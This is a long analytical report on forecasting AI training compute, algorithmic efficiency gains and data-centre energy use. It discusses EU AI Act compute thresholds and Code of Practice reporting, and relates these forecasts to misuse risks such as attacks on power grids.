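The latest count doesn't settle the matter. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out. The list stops in mid-2025, when the count was already within the range of 32 to 64 forecast for the end of that year. The forecast for the end of 2026 is 51 to 119. For 10^26 FLOP, the list has numerical estimates above the threshold for only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the second is marked as speculative. Including Grok 4 brings the count to three, which is the bottom of the range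 forecast for 2025.

A rival forecast gives similar numbers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from investment in the largest training run instead of the world's total compute. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's median of 24. The projection falls to about 10 if AI progress disappoints investors and rises to about 80 in an investment boom. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. If the database has missed many models, both forecasts will be too low.

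### What compute adds to a pathway

Forecasts like these help estimate how many models will have a dangerous capability. Suppose that finding unknown flaws in industrial control software, a step in the blackout pathway, first becomes possible with 10^27 FLOP of training. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are two models above that level by the end of 2026, 10 by the end of 2027 and 27 by the end of 2028. If each developer's safeguards have some chance of failing, a gang has many more chances to misuse such a model in 2028 than in 2026. These dates are probably too late, since better training methods will reduce the compute needed.

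The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 companies, and OpenAI and Google account for 14 of the models. If one company releases three models with the same safeguards, an attacker has fewer than three independent chances to get past them.

Compute also helps to estimate how soon a weaker developer will reach a given level. A developer that now trains with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current compute in about 17 months if its compute grew fivefold each year, or in 40 months if it could only double each year. A developer assessing a particular rival should therefore look at that rival's funding and chip orders, as the industry trend may not apply to it.

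Compute also limits how many copies of a model can run at once, which affects how many attacks the model could carry out and how hard a group of agents would be to contain. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. The hardware that trained a model can therefore process about three times as many tokens per day when running it, if utilisation is the same.

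Suppose a company trained a model like Llama 3.1 405B in 90 days. The same chips could then process about 520 billion tokens a day. A copy running nonstop at 50 tokens per second processes 4.3 million tokens a day, so the company could run about 120,000 copies at once. Chip utilisation is often much lower when a model generates text than when it trains, but even a tenth as many copies would be ten times the roughly 1,200 agents that were in contact with one another during the intrusion into Hugging Face.

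Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold. It also found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so a criminal gang may have to pay more to run thousands of copies of a model. A gang with an open-weight model is limited by the computing power it can rent or steal, not by the size of the developer's data centres.

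### GPT-5 and the weaker link to capability

Using compute forecasts to predict capability depends on a reasonably stable relationship between training compute and capability. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, if OpenAI had done so again, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

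Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order for those tasks.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI put more effort into post-training, the later phase in which developers refine a model, partly through reinforcement learning. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which made extra post-training much more valuable. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model that would once have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and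 the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time than competition allowed.

Epoch AI doesn't have OpenAI's figures, so this is a judgement. It also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and if experiments were included, GPT-5's total compute might well exceed GPT-4.5's.

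Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Fivefold annual growth over that period would have meant a 56-fold increase. The fivefold trend describes the largest models, which were not always the best ones, and the best ones matter more for a risk pathway.

Epoch AI expects the old pattern to return. By one estimate, developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it matches pre-training after eight months, and from then on total training compute has to grow quickly too. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't check this prediction without an estimate of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra.

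A model's training compute doesn't include inference compute, the computing power used when somebody runs the model. Yet a user can often get a better result from the same model by letting it reason for longer or, as with Kimi K3's simulated attacks, by trying several times.

In one of the Code's recitals, signatories recognise that risk assessment should include the computing resources available when the model runs, as far as they are reasonably foreseeable. A forecaster could do the same by estimating both the training compute at which a capability appears and the amount users would have to spend per task.

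### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Commission's research service, argues that training compute is still the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before release. A developer can estimate it before training starts. Outsiders may be able to check it without seeing the developer's secrets, for instance through the companies that rent out the chips. Training compute also tracks cost, so a threshold applies mainly to companies that can afford to comply.

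They acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because models now reason at the time of use and train on data written by other models. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The non-profit Partnership on AI makes the stronger objection that the threshold is an imprecise proxy for risk. Compute can't show whether a model has good safeguards, who uses it or whether its developer has published the parameters. Two models trained with 10^26 FLOP each could pose very different risks if one is open to anyone and the other only to vetted hospitals.

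The threshold can miss a small model that learned from a much larger one, and it can include old models that are no longer advanced. The law provides a remedy for both errors, but the Commission first has to notice the small model, and contesting the presumption takes time and staff for both the provider and the Commission.

The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter were mainly worried about including too many models. In the statement they published with the European Commission's final text, they warned that 10^25 FLOP may soon no longer single out the most advanced models. The forecasts support this warning. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the threshold, but Grok 4 used about 13 times as much compute.

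Their statement makes the problem look larger than it is, though, because it compares the 5 to 15 providers they had planned for with the hundreds of models they warned of. The 12 companies on Epoch AI's list are still within the planned range, and some of them may not offer their models in Europe. The AI Office's workload depends on the number of both providers and models, since each provider has one safety framework but normally reports on each model.

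One alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest model. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest model's compute would do roughly this. The median forecast is that the rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of about 6 to 35.

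Such a rule would keep the number of models manageable, but it would release a model from scrutiny when somebody trained a bigger one, even if the older model could still help to build a weapon. The cut-off would also depend heavily on a single estimate of the largest model's training compute. When xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 with about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the cut-off would have moved to 4.6 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, would have fallen below it on Epoch AI's central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25.

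Compute is better used to decide which models to test and when. Under the Code, signatories can already set the amounts of training compute at which they run extra evaluations of their own models during development. Regulators would need somebody to follow the trend and adjust the threshold. The chairs found that nobody at the AI Office had this job, and recommended a foresight unit to do it.

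## Forecasting algorithmic efficiency

A compute forecast is not enough on its own, because developers keep learning to get more out of the same amount of compute. If finding unknown flaws in industrial control software took 10^26 FLOP of training today, a developer with better methods and data might need only 10^25 FLOP in a year or two, which many more organisations could afford. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain differ widely, from less than twofold to about sixtyfold.

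### Holding performance fixed

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, a developer could reach the same accuracy with 44 times less compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

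To forecast, one assumes that the gain continues at a steady rate:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today / g^t

Here g is the yearly gain. If g is 3, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. The same gain helps a developer with a constant budget, so forecasters also use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If the largest training run grows fivefold in a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

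The term "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because these measurements usually include gains from better training data.

### Three estimates and their data

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) provide the standard historical estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two tests of how well a model predicts text, and found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. This is a 2.8-fold gain a year, which most people round to three. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold. The study covers only pre-training, and its data end before developers trained models to reason at length. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false and could bias the result in either direction.

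Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a wider range of tests. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and then fitted this formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In the formula, k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k required models that differed in size but not in method. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

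That figure depends heavily on which model family k comes from. The yearly gain is 4 with k from Llama 2 alone and 20 with k from Llama 3.1. The full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher grouped models released between March 2023 and September 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he drew a line through the successive records for the least training compute used to reach it. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

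The individual lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. Without the steepest line, which starts with xAI's Grok-3, the weighted average drops from 57 to about 25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Grok-3's level about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, but training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. The line stays implausibly steep even without Grok-3. The median, 16, is less sensitive to such cases and so summarizes these data better. Scher's overall estimate is a gain of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

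In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho, the lead author of both studies, gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and says this guess might change from day to day.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Frontier progress is how much the best models would improve through better methods if compute stayed the same. Researchers can measure catch-up progress from released models, but for frontier progress they have to estimate what older methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone used with them.

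Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower knows that the goal is achievable, can copy whatever the leader has published, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. In a risk pathway, the frontier rate helps determine when a model can first write attack code for industrial software, and the catch-up rate helps determine how many other developers can soon build such a model.

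Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued in the comments on Scher's post that the paper's method overstates even catch-up. Developers may train newer models to do well on the benchmarks, and more of the questions may have leaked into the training data. Newer models also reason for longer when people use them, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

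Scher replied that the cost of use hardly matters for catastrophic misuse, and cited a study in which each successful cyber exploit cost about $24. This is convincing for the blackout pathway, since a gang that hopes to extort millions can pay for a lot of reasoning. The first two objections are harder to dismiss, because a developer can raise a benchmark score without making its model better at breaking into a power grid.

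Scher and Shah ended up with similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that a year later somebody would reach roughly the same score with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold gain, and Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold gain. Shah expected his number to overstate real catch-up, but he agreed that threefold was too low.

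### Gains that depend on scale

The formula for falling compute needs assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency gain, whatever their budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, the innovations they tested cut compute needs by less than tenfold. Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, so the tested innovations left most of it unexplained.

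They found much of the rest by varying model size. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grows with compute. It was about 8-fold at a low level of performance, 29-fold at a higher one, and about 77-fold when extrapolated to the training runs of 2017. In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

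This also makes g depend on the baseline. If developers invent nothing new but train ever larger transformers, their efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% figure is therefore projecting growth in compute.

However, the experiments were small, with the largest transformer having 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that an earlier version of the study extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out post-training and relies on other researchers' estimates of the gains from better data.

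Data may be the larger factor. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year. These experiments are also small, and Patel and Han think careful data filtering may matter less for large models. Because they used only public material, their result is a rough guide to what a small developer without trade secrets could gain.

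If efficiency gains do depend on scale, the formula that assumes a steady rate overestimates how quickly the compute needed will fall to small budgets, because each new method saves less as that amount falls. Gains could also slow if growth in compute slows. A developer can still use the formula for a drop in the compute needed from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, where both amounts are large, but should be much more careful about using it for a drop to 10^22 FLOP.

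### How soon others can afford a capability

The time for the required compute to fall tenfold is ln 10 / ln g. The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly gain | Source | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, small models | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
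| 16 | Scher, median | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Converting compute into money gives a rough idea of who might be able to afford the capability. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, the final training run costs about $112 million at 10^26 FLOP, $11 million at 10^25 and $1.1 million at 10^24. Only large companies and governments could afford $112 million, but $1.1 million is about twice the average ransom payment that SaferAI assumed for its ransomware gangs. A gang would also need engineers, data and money for failed experiments, so the real cost would be higher.

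Cheaper hardware shortens the wait further. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, as it did for AI chips in the past, then at g = 3 the cost falls tenfold in 1.6 years instead of 2.1. Followers also increase their spending. If a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute doubles its compute and triples its efficiency each year, it matches the leader's current performance in about 15 months, instead of 40 with compute growth alone.

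The effect on the number of well-known models may be smaller than these figures suggest. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that developers will release about 34 models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028 and about 48 above 10^25. Lowering the compute requirement tenfold would therefore add only about 14 models that year. Most of the new entrants would probably be organisations whose models never appear in a database of notable models.

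For estimating who else could train such a model, a 10- to 20-fold yearly efficiency gain fits the recent evidence better than a threefold gain. At the faster rate, the compute needed would fall tenfold in about 9 to 12 months, rather than 2.1 years. A developer that plans its defences around 2.1 years would be more than a year late if the faster rate is correct.

Distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can shorten the wait again. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. At g = 3, ordinary progress would take a little over three years to reduce training compute by as much. But DistilBERT was a small language model, and the same ratio may not hold for attack code.

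A follower can use distillation to reproduce a capability cheaply, but only after somebody has trained a larger model and the follower has obtained enough of its outputs. The larger model's developer can slow this down by restricting access. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate leaves out distilled models to isolate the effect of a model's own training compute. That makes sense for studying methods, but a forecast of who can build a dangerous model should include them, because the harm an attacker can do with a model doesn't depend on how they saved money building it.

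### More access for followers, more performance for leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more organisations can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every organisation can get more performance for the same money.

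Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training and a follower spends $100 million. If training becomes ten times cheaper, the follower can build what the leader had before, but the leader can now build what would previously have cost $10 billion. So the largest spenders usually encounter a dangerous capability before others do. Pilz and colleagues conclude that leaders should use the time before others catch up to test for such capabilities, warn governments and build defences, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

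A developer's lead in AI capability protects people only if somebody uses it to fix flaws before followers catch up. Once a follower's model can find and exploit a flaw in an electricity distributor's software, it is dangerous however far ahead the leader has moved, because an even better model adds little to that particular attack. If the leader's model found the flaw a year earlier and the distributor installed the repair, the follower's model is much less useful to attackers. Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology, attackers may keep the advantage even against defenders with better models.

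The basic argument of Pilz and colleagues assumes that everybody gets the same efficiency gains, though they acknowledge that companies keep some of their methods and data secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same point about models with small training budgets, which may catch up much more slowly but still catch up in the long run as long as the field shares some of its progress.

An attacker doesn't have to wait for training to become affordable if somebody publishes the parameters of a capable model. In cyber skills, open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by about four to seven months, which is shorter than most of the waits in the table. Efficiency forecasts are therefore more useful for predicting which companies and states could train such a model, including companies that might then publish it, than for predicting what a gang will soon be able to do.

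### Prices as a cross-check

Prices can be used to check estimates of algorithmic efficiency without guessing a company's training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divided by the fall in hardware costs. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure for graduate-level science questions as 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

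That paper treats the similarity to the threefold gain in pre-training as agreement between two kinds of measurement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the match is largely a coincidence, because one number is for training and the other for running a model, and that distillation explains most of the fall in running costs. The second reading is more cautious and probably better, because a company can make a model much cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train. The price data therefore don't rule out faster efficiency gains in training.

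Whether price is measured per token or per answer matters even more. Scher found that the price per token for a given benchmark score fell 37-fold a year at the median and 82-fold in a weighted average. But newer models often use many more tokens per answer. Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better and used about a tenth of the training compute. It cost about the same per token but more to run, because its answers were much longer.

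The price per completed task would settle this, but the data are poor. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates a quality-adjusted index of this price. Its central estimate is a rise since April 2025, but the interval runs from a fall to a much larger rise. The main difficulty is measuring the number of tokens per task. Two thirds of the observations use a count from a later date because nobody recorded one at the time.

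These findings are compatible because the same task can become cheaper while people pay more for the best model, which does harder tasks and reasons for longer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year even as the cost of reaching a fixed score fell.

The cost of one attempt at a fixed task is the useful number for a pathway. The Firefox attacks in Epoch AI's experiment cost about $1,000 per release. If that cost fell five- to tenfold in a year, as benchmark costs have, it would be $100 to $200, and a gang with the same budget could make five to ten times as many attempts. Using the fall in the price per token instead could exaggerate the drop in cost several times over.

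### What only developers know

Companies hold much of the information that would narrow these ranges. They seldom publish how much compute they use for post-training, so none of the estimates fully captures the gains from it. Anthropic has estimated those gains at about threefold a year, but Epoch AI notes that the estimate was informal and had no published reasoning.

In the European Commission's final text of the Code, Measure 7.5 requires the Model Report to include information that helps the AI Office understand whether a model materially changes the systemic-risk landscape. Examples include descriptions of "scaling laws that suggest novel ways of improving model capabilities", of new architectures that materially improve computational efficiency, and of training techniques that make it more practical to spread a training run over several sites. The last could matter a great deal to anyone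 trying to spot large training runs by looking for large data centres.

The drafters seem to have considered this information urgent. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver its full report up to 15 business days late, but the interim report it sends instead must cover Measure 7.5. Measure 7.3 adds a high-level description of the techniques the signatory plans to use over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to develop its own.

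Measure 7.5 is a limited source for forecasts. It gives examples but doesn't require a figure for the yearly gain. A signatory normally reports when it brings a model to market, which may be months after its researchers found the improvement. Rival developers don't automatically see the report either, so they have to guess each other's gains. Only the AI Office receives reports from all signatories, and it could combine them into an estimate of g without revealing anybody's methods. Developers could also make such an estimate together, since Measure 1.1 lets them base their timelines for reaching higher risk tiers on forecasts produced with other providers.

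### When AI systems do the research

All of these rates come from the past, and AI systems now do some of the work that produces efficiency gains. If they speed it up, a forecast that holds g constant will underestimate future gains. Suppose g has been 3 and research now runs at one and a half times its old pace. Then g becomes 3^1.5, or about 5.2, and the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold in 17 months instead of 25. If the pace doubles, g becomes 9 and the tenfold fall takes 13 months.

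There is some evidence of faster progress. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of the best models had grown 1.95 times as fast since April 2024 as before. However, they attribute the faster growth mainly to reasoning models, which people could have invented without help from AI. Their method also falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, when they ran it on simulated data that had none.

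However, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The finding is self-reported and does not rule out a smaller speed-up. If the pace rose by half, progress forecast to take two years would arrive about eight months early.

Whether a larger speed-up is coming depends partly on how much efficiency gains need compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately extreme formula:

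capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. If automated researchers then raise A to 100 while T stays at 10, capability is still 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If T then doubles, capability rises to 400, whereas the old algorithms would have reached only 200. If capability works this way, the gains from automated research arrive only as fast as companies can build data centres.

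The same paper gives a reason for doubt, which is that past innovations may have favoured large scale because developers were expanding compute and looked for methods that would exploit it. Automated researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for other methods and find them. Better data are another possible route. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could simply test.

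Epoch AI's newsletter favors the view that compute strongly limits progress, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year at roughly 15% if AI systems take over AI research. A developer that uses g in a forecast should therefore allow a wider margin of error for faster progress than for slower progress, and should re-estimate g every few months. In simulations with moderate noise, the *Rosetta Stone* method took two to three months to detect a doubling in the pace of progress across all models, and much longer with noisier data.

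## Forecasting energy use

Better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, but the chips still need electricity, and a power plant is harder to keep secret than a training method. Developers can use energy forecasts in three ways. They can estimate how much compute the industry can run, since the supply of power limits it. They can identify who is building capacity, since outsiders can see new substations and cooling equipment. They can also assess the harm that data centres may do to power grids and the environment, which some legal scholars regard as a systemic risk in its own right.

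### From gigawatts to training compute

To convert a site's power into compute, a forecaster first works out how many chips it can run:

chips = facility power ÷ (facility overhead × server overhead × power per chip)

Multiplying that number by peak speed, utilisation and time then gives the training compute.

Facility overhead covers cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database assumes a factor of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around the AI chips. Epoch AI often uses a factor of 1.74, which it takes from one of Nvidia's newer servers. Nvidia rates the H100 chip at up to 700 watts.

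A site with one gigawatt (GW) of power, a little over half of Seattle's peak consumption, could therefore run 1,000,000,000 ÷ (1.4 × 1.74 × 700), or about 590,000 H100s. At 989 trillion operations per second each and 30% utilisation, they would perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, three times the estimate for Grok 4. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Training compute in FLOP |
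|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Facility overhead of 1.2 instead of 1.4 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| Utilisation of 50% instead of 30% | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak speed | 3.0 × 10^27 |
| Chips as efficient as those expected at a Google site in 2028 | 4.2 × 10^27 |
| Half the chips serve users instead of training | 0.8 × 10^27 |
| A run of 30 days instead of 100 | 0.5 × 10^27 |

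The first four changes together would give 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, almost eleven times the starting case, from the same gigawatt. The choice of chip matters most. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the power for computing equipment at that site will grow 1.7-fold by the third quarter of 2028, from 237 to 395 megawatts (MW). The site's computing capacity would grow 4.5-fold, from the equivalent of 199,000 H100s to 904,000, because Google would install newer chips.

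Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled each year. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. At these rates, power grows about 8-fold over three years and compute about 125-fold, so forecasters who assume that compute grows in step with power will greatly underestimate compute.

By the same arithmetic, a developer in the starting case could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days with less than 7 MW. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, gives 10 to 25 MW as the usual range for a traditional data centre. Nobody could identify such a run by its electricity use, so energy data are useful only for the very largest runs.

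### Power as a ceiling

If trends continue, training a frontier model could take 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than the roughly 7 GW that the largest power plant in the United States can generate. Ostrovsky doesn't expect this to stop AI companies, because they could link several data centres by fibre-optic cable and train one model across all of them. A report covered in Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially* also forecasts that developers may have to spread training over several sites.

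The cost of power is unlikely to be the obstacle either. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data centre at about $30 billion per gigawatt. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would use about $0.9 billion of electricity. A company that can afford the chips can also afford to pay well above the market rate for power, or build its own plant. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days.

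On-site gas has limits too, though. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which summarises its April 2026 report, estimates that a data centre relying on on-site gas has to build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it needs, because AI loads vary widely and the supply must never fail. Gas turbines are in short supply, and developers have started clearing land or building for only about a fifth of the planned US projects. The report also forecasts that a shortage of the memory used in AI chips will last until at least the end of 2027. Power is one of several bottlenecks, and a power shortage seems more likely to delay a large training run by months than to prevent it.

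### Finding and measuring the largest sites

Companies can build a data centre on empty land and have it running in less than two years. Anyone who spots the construction early therefore has at least a year's warning that a rival will have more compute.

Epoch AI finds AI data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Analysts distinguish them from warehouses by their rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. They then count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the units can remove. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the cooling capacity gives an estimate of the power used for computing. At one Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity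 listed in a permit.

Permits can reveal plans that aren't yet visible. Backup generators run on diesel, so operators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may list the number and size of the generators and the buildings still to come. Epoch AI's six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

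Epoch AI's analysis suggests that four fifths of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be larger when the analysts misread the equipment. They once mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for a different type and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building, which was impossible for its size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, so the method doesn't work on them.

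In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Much of the rest may be in sites under 100 MW, which are easier to miss. Trackers also disagree about the largest sites. Epoch AI expected Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach a gigawatt, but the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to datacenterrichness's *Data Centers 2026*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and doesn't publish it, so outsiders can't easily find out why the two differ.

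These estimates are still accurate enough to show large gaps between countries or companies. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. At equal utilisation, a training run that took a month on Colossus 2 would take more than a year at Horinger. The gap would still be large if either estimate were off by 40%, although Huawei could narrow it by combining several sites.

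Connecting a building to a model is much harder. xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus 1 in Memphis, but Epoch AI's list of record-breaking sites now gives Anthropic as the user. Satellite images can't show whether one company has started renting chips from another, or whether the chips are training a model, running experiments or serving customers. Epoch AI also notes that neighbouring buildings in its database may not share a network. A rival that adds a gigawatt of capacity probably could train a larger model, but the new capacity is only weak evidence that it is doing so.

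### Global projections and projects that never get built

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose 50%. In the IEA's central projection, all data centres use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity, and consumption at AI-focused ones triples.

This is almost the same as the 945 TWh in the base case of the agency's 2025 report, *Energy demand from AI*. That report also had three other cases, Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds, to allow for different rates of AI uptake, efficiency gains and bottlenecks in the energy sector. In its 2026 update, the agency considers the more aggressive scenarios less likely in the near term because of bottlenecks, but thinks demand could be higher than projected after 2030.

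Other forecasters expect much more. Ostrovsky projects from current trends that AI data centres in the United States alone will reach 100 GW by the end of the decade. If they ran at 70% of capacity on average, they would use about 610 TWh a year, almost two thirds of the IEA's figure for all data centres worldwide. The report in Latitude Media forecasts 50 GW for the same year, which is easier to reconcile with the IEA's total. The two figures differ mostly because of different assumptions about whether bottlenecks will slow the trend, and a developer should plan for both.

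None of these forecasts is a fully independent check on compute forecasts. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* notes that the IEA's 2025 projection used projected AI server shipments as a key input. If the shipment forecast is wrong, the electricity forecast will be wrong in the same direction.

Applications for grid connections are a worse guide than any of these projections. By August 2026, large users had asked to draw 474 GW from the main Texas grid, more than five times its record demand, and about 90% of the requests were for data centres. The IEA's 950 TWh is equivalent to an average of 108 GW worldwide, and the requests from data centres in Texas alone were about four times that. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres would need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by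 2030*. Most of these projects will never be built at the size requested. Work can also stop after construction begins, as it did in January 2025 when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site.

A forecaster can discount projects by stage, for example by counting all capacity that already has cooling equipment, most of what has a roof and little of what exists only in a queue. Epoch AI similarly leaves out planned sites where construction hasn't begun.

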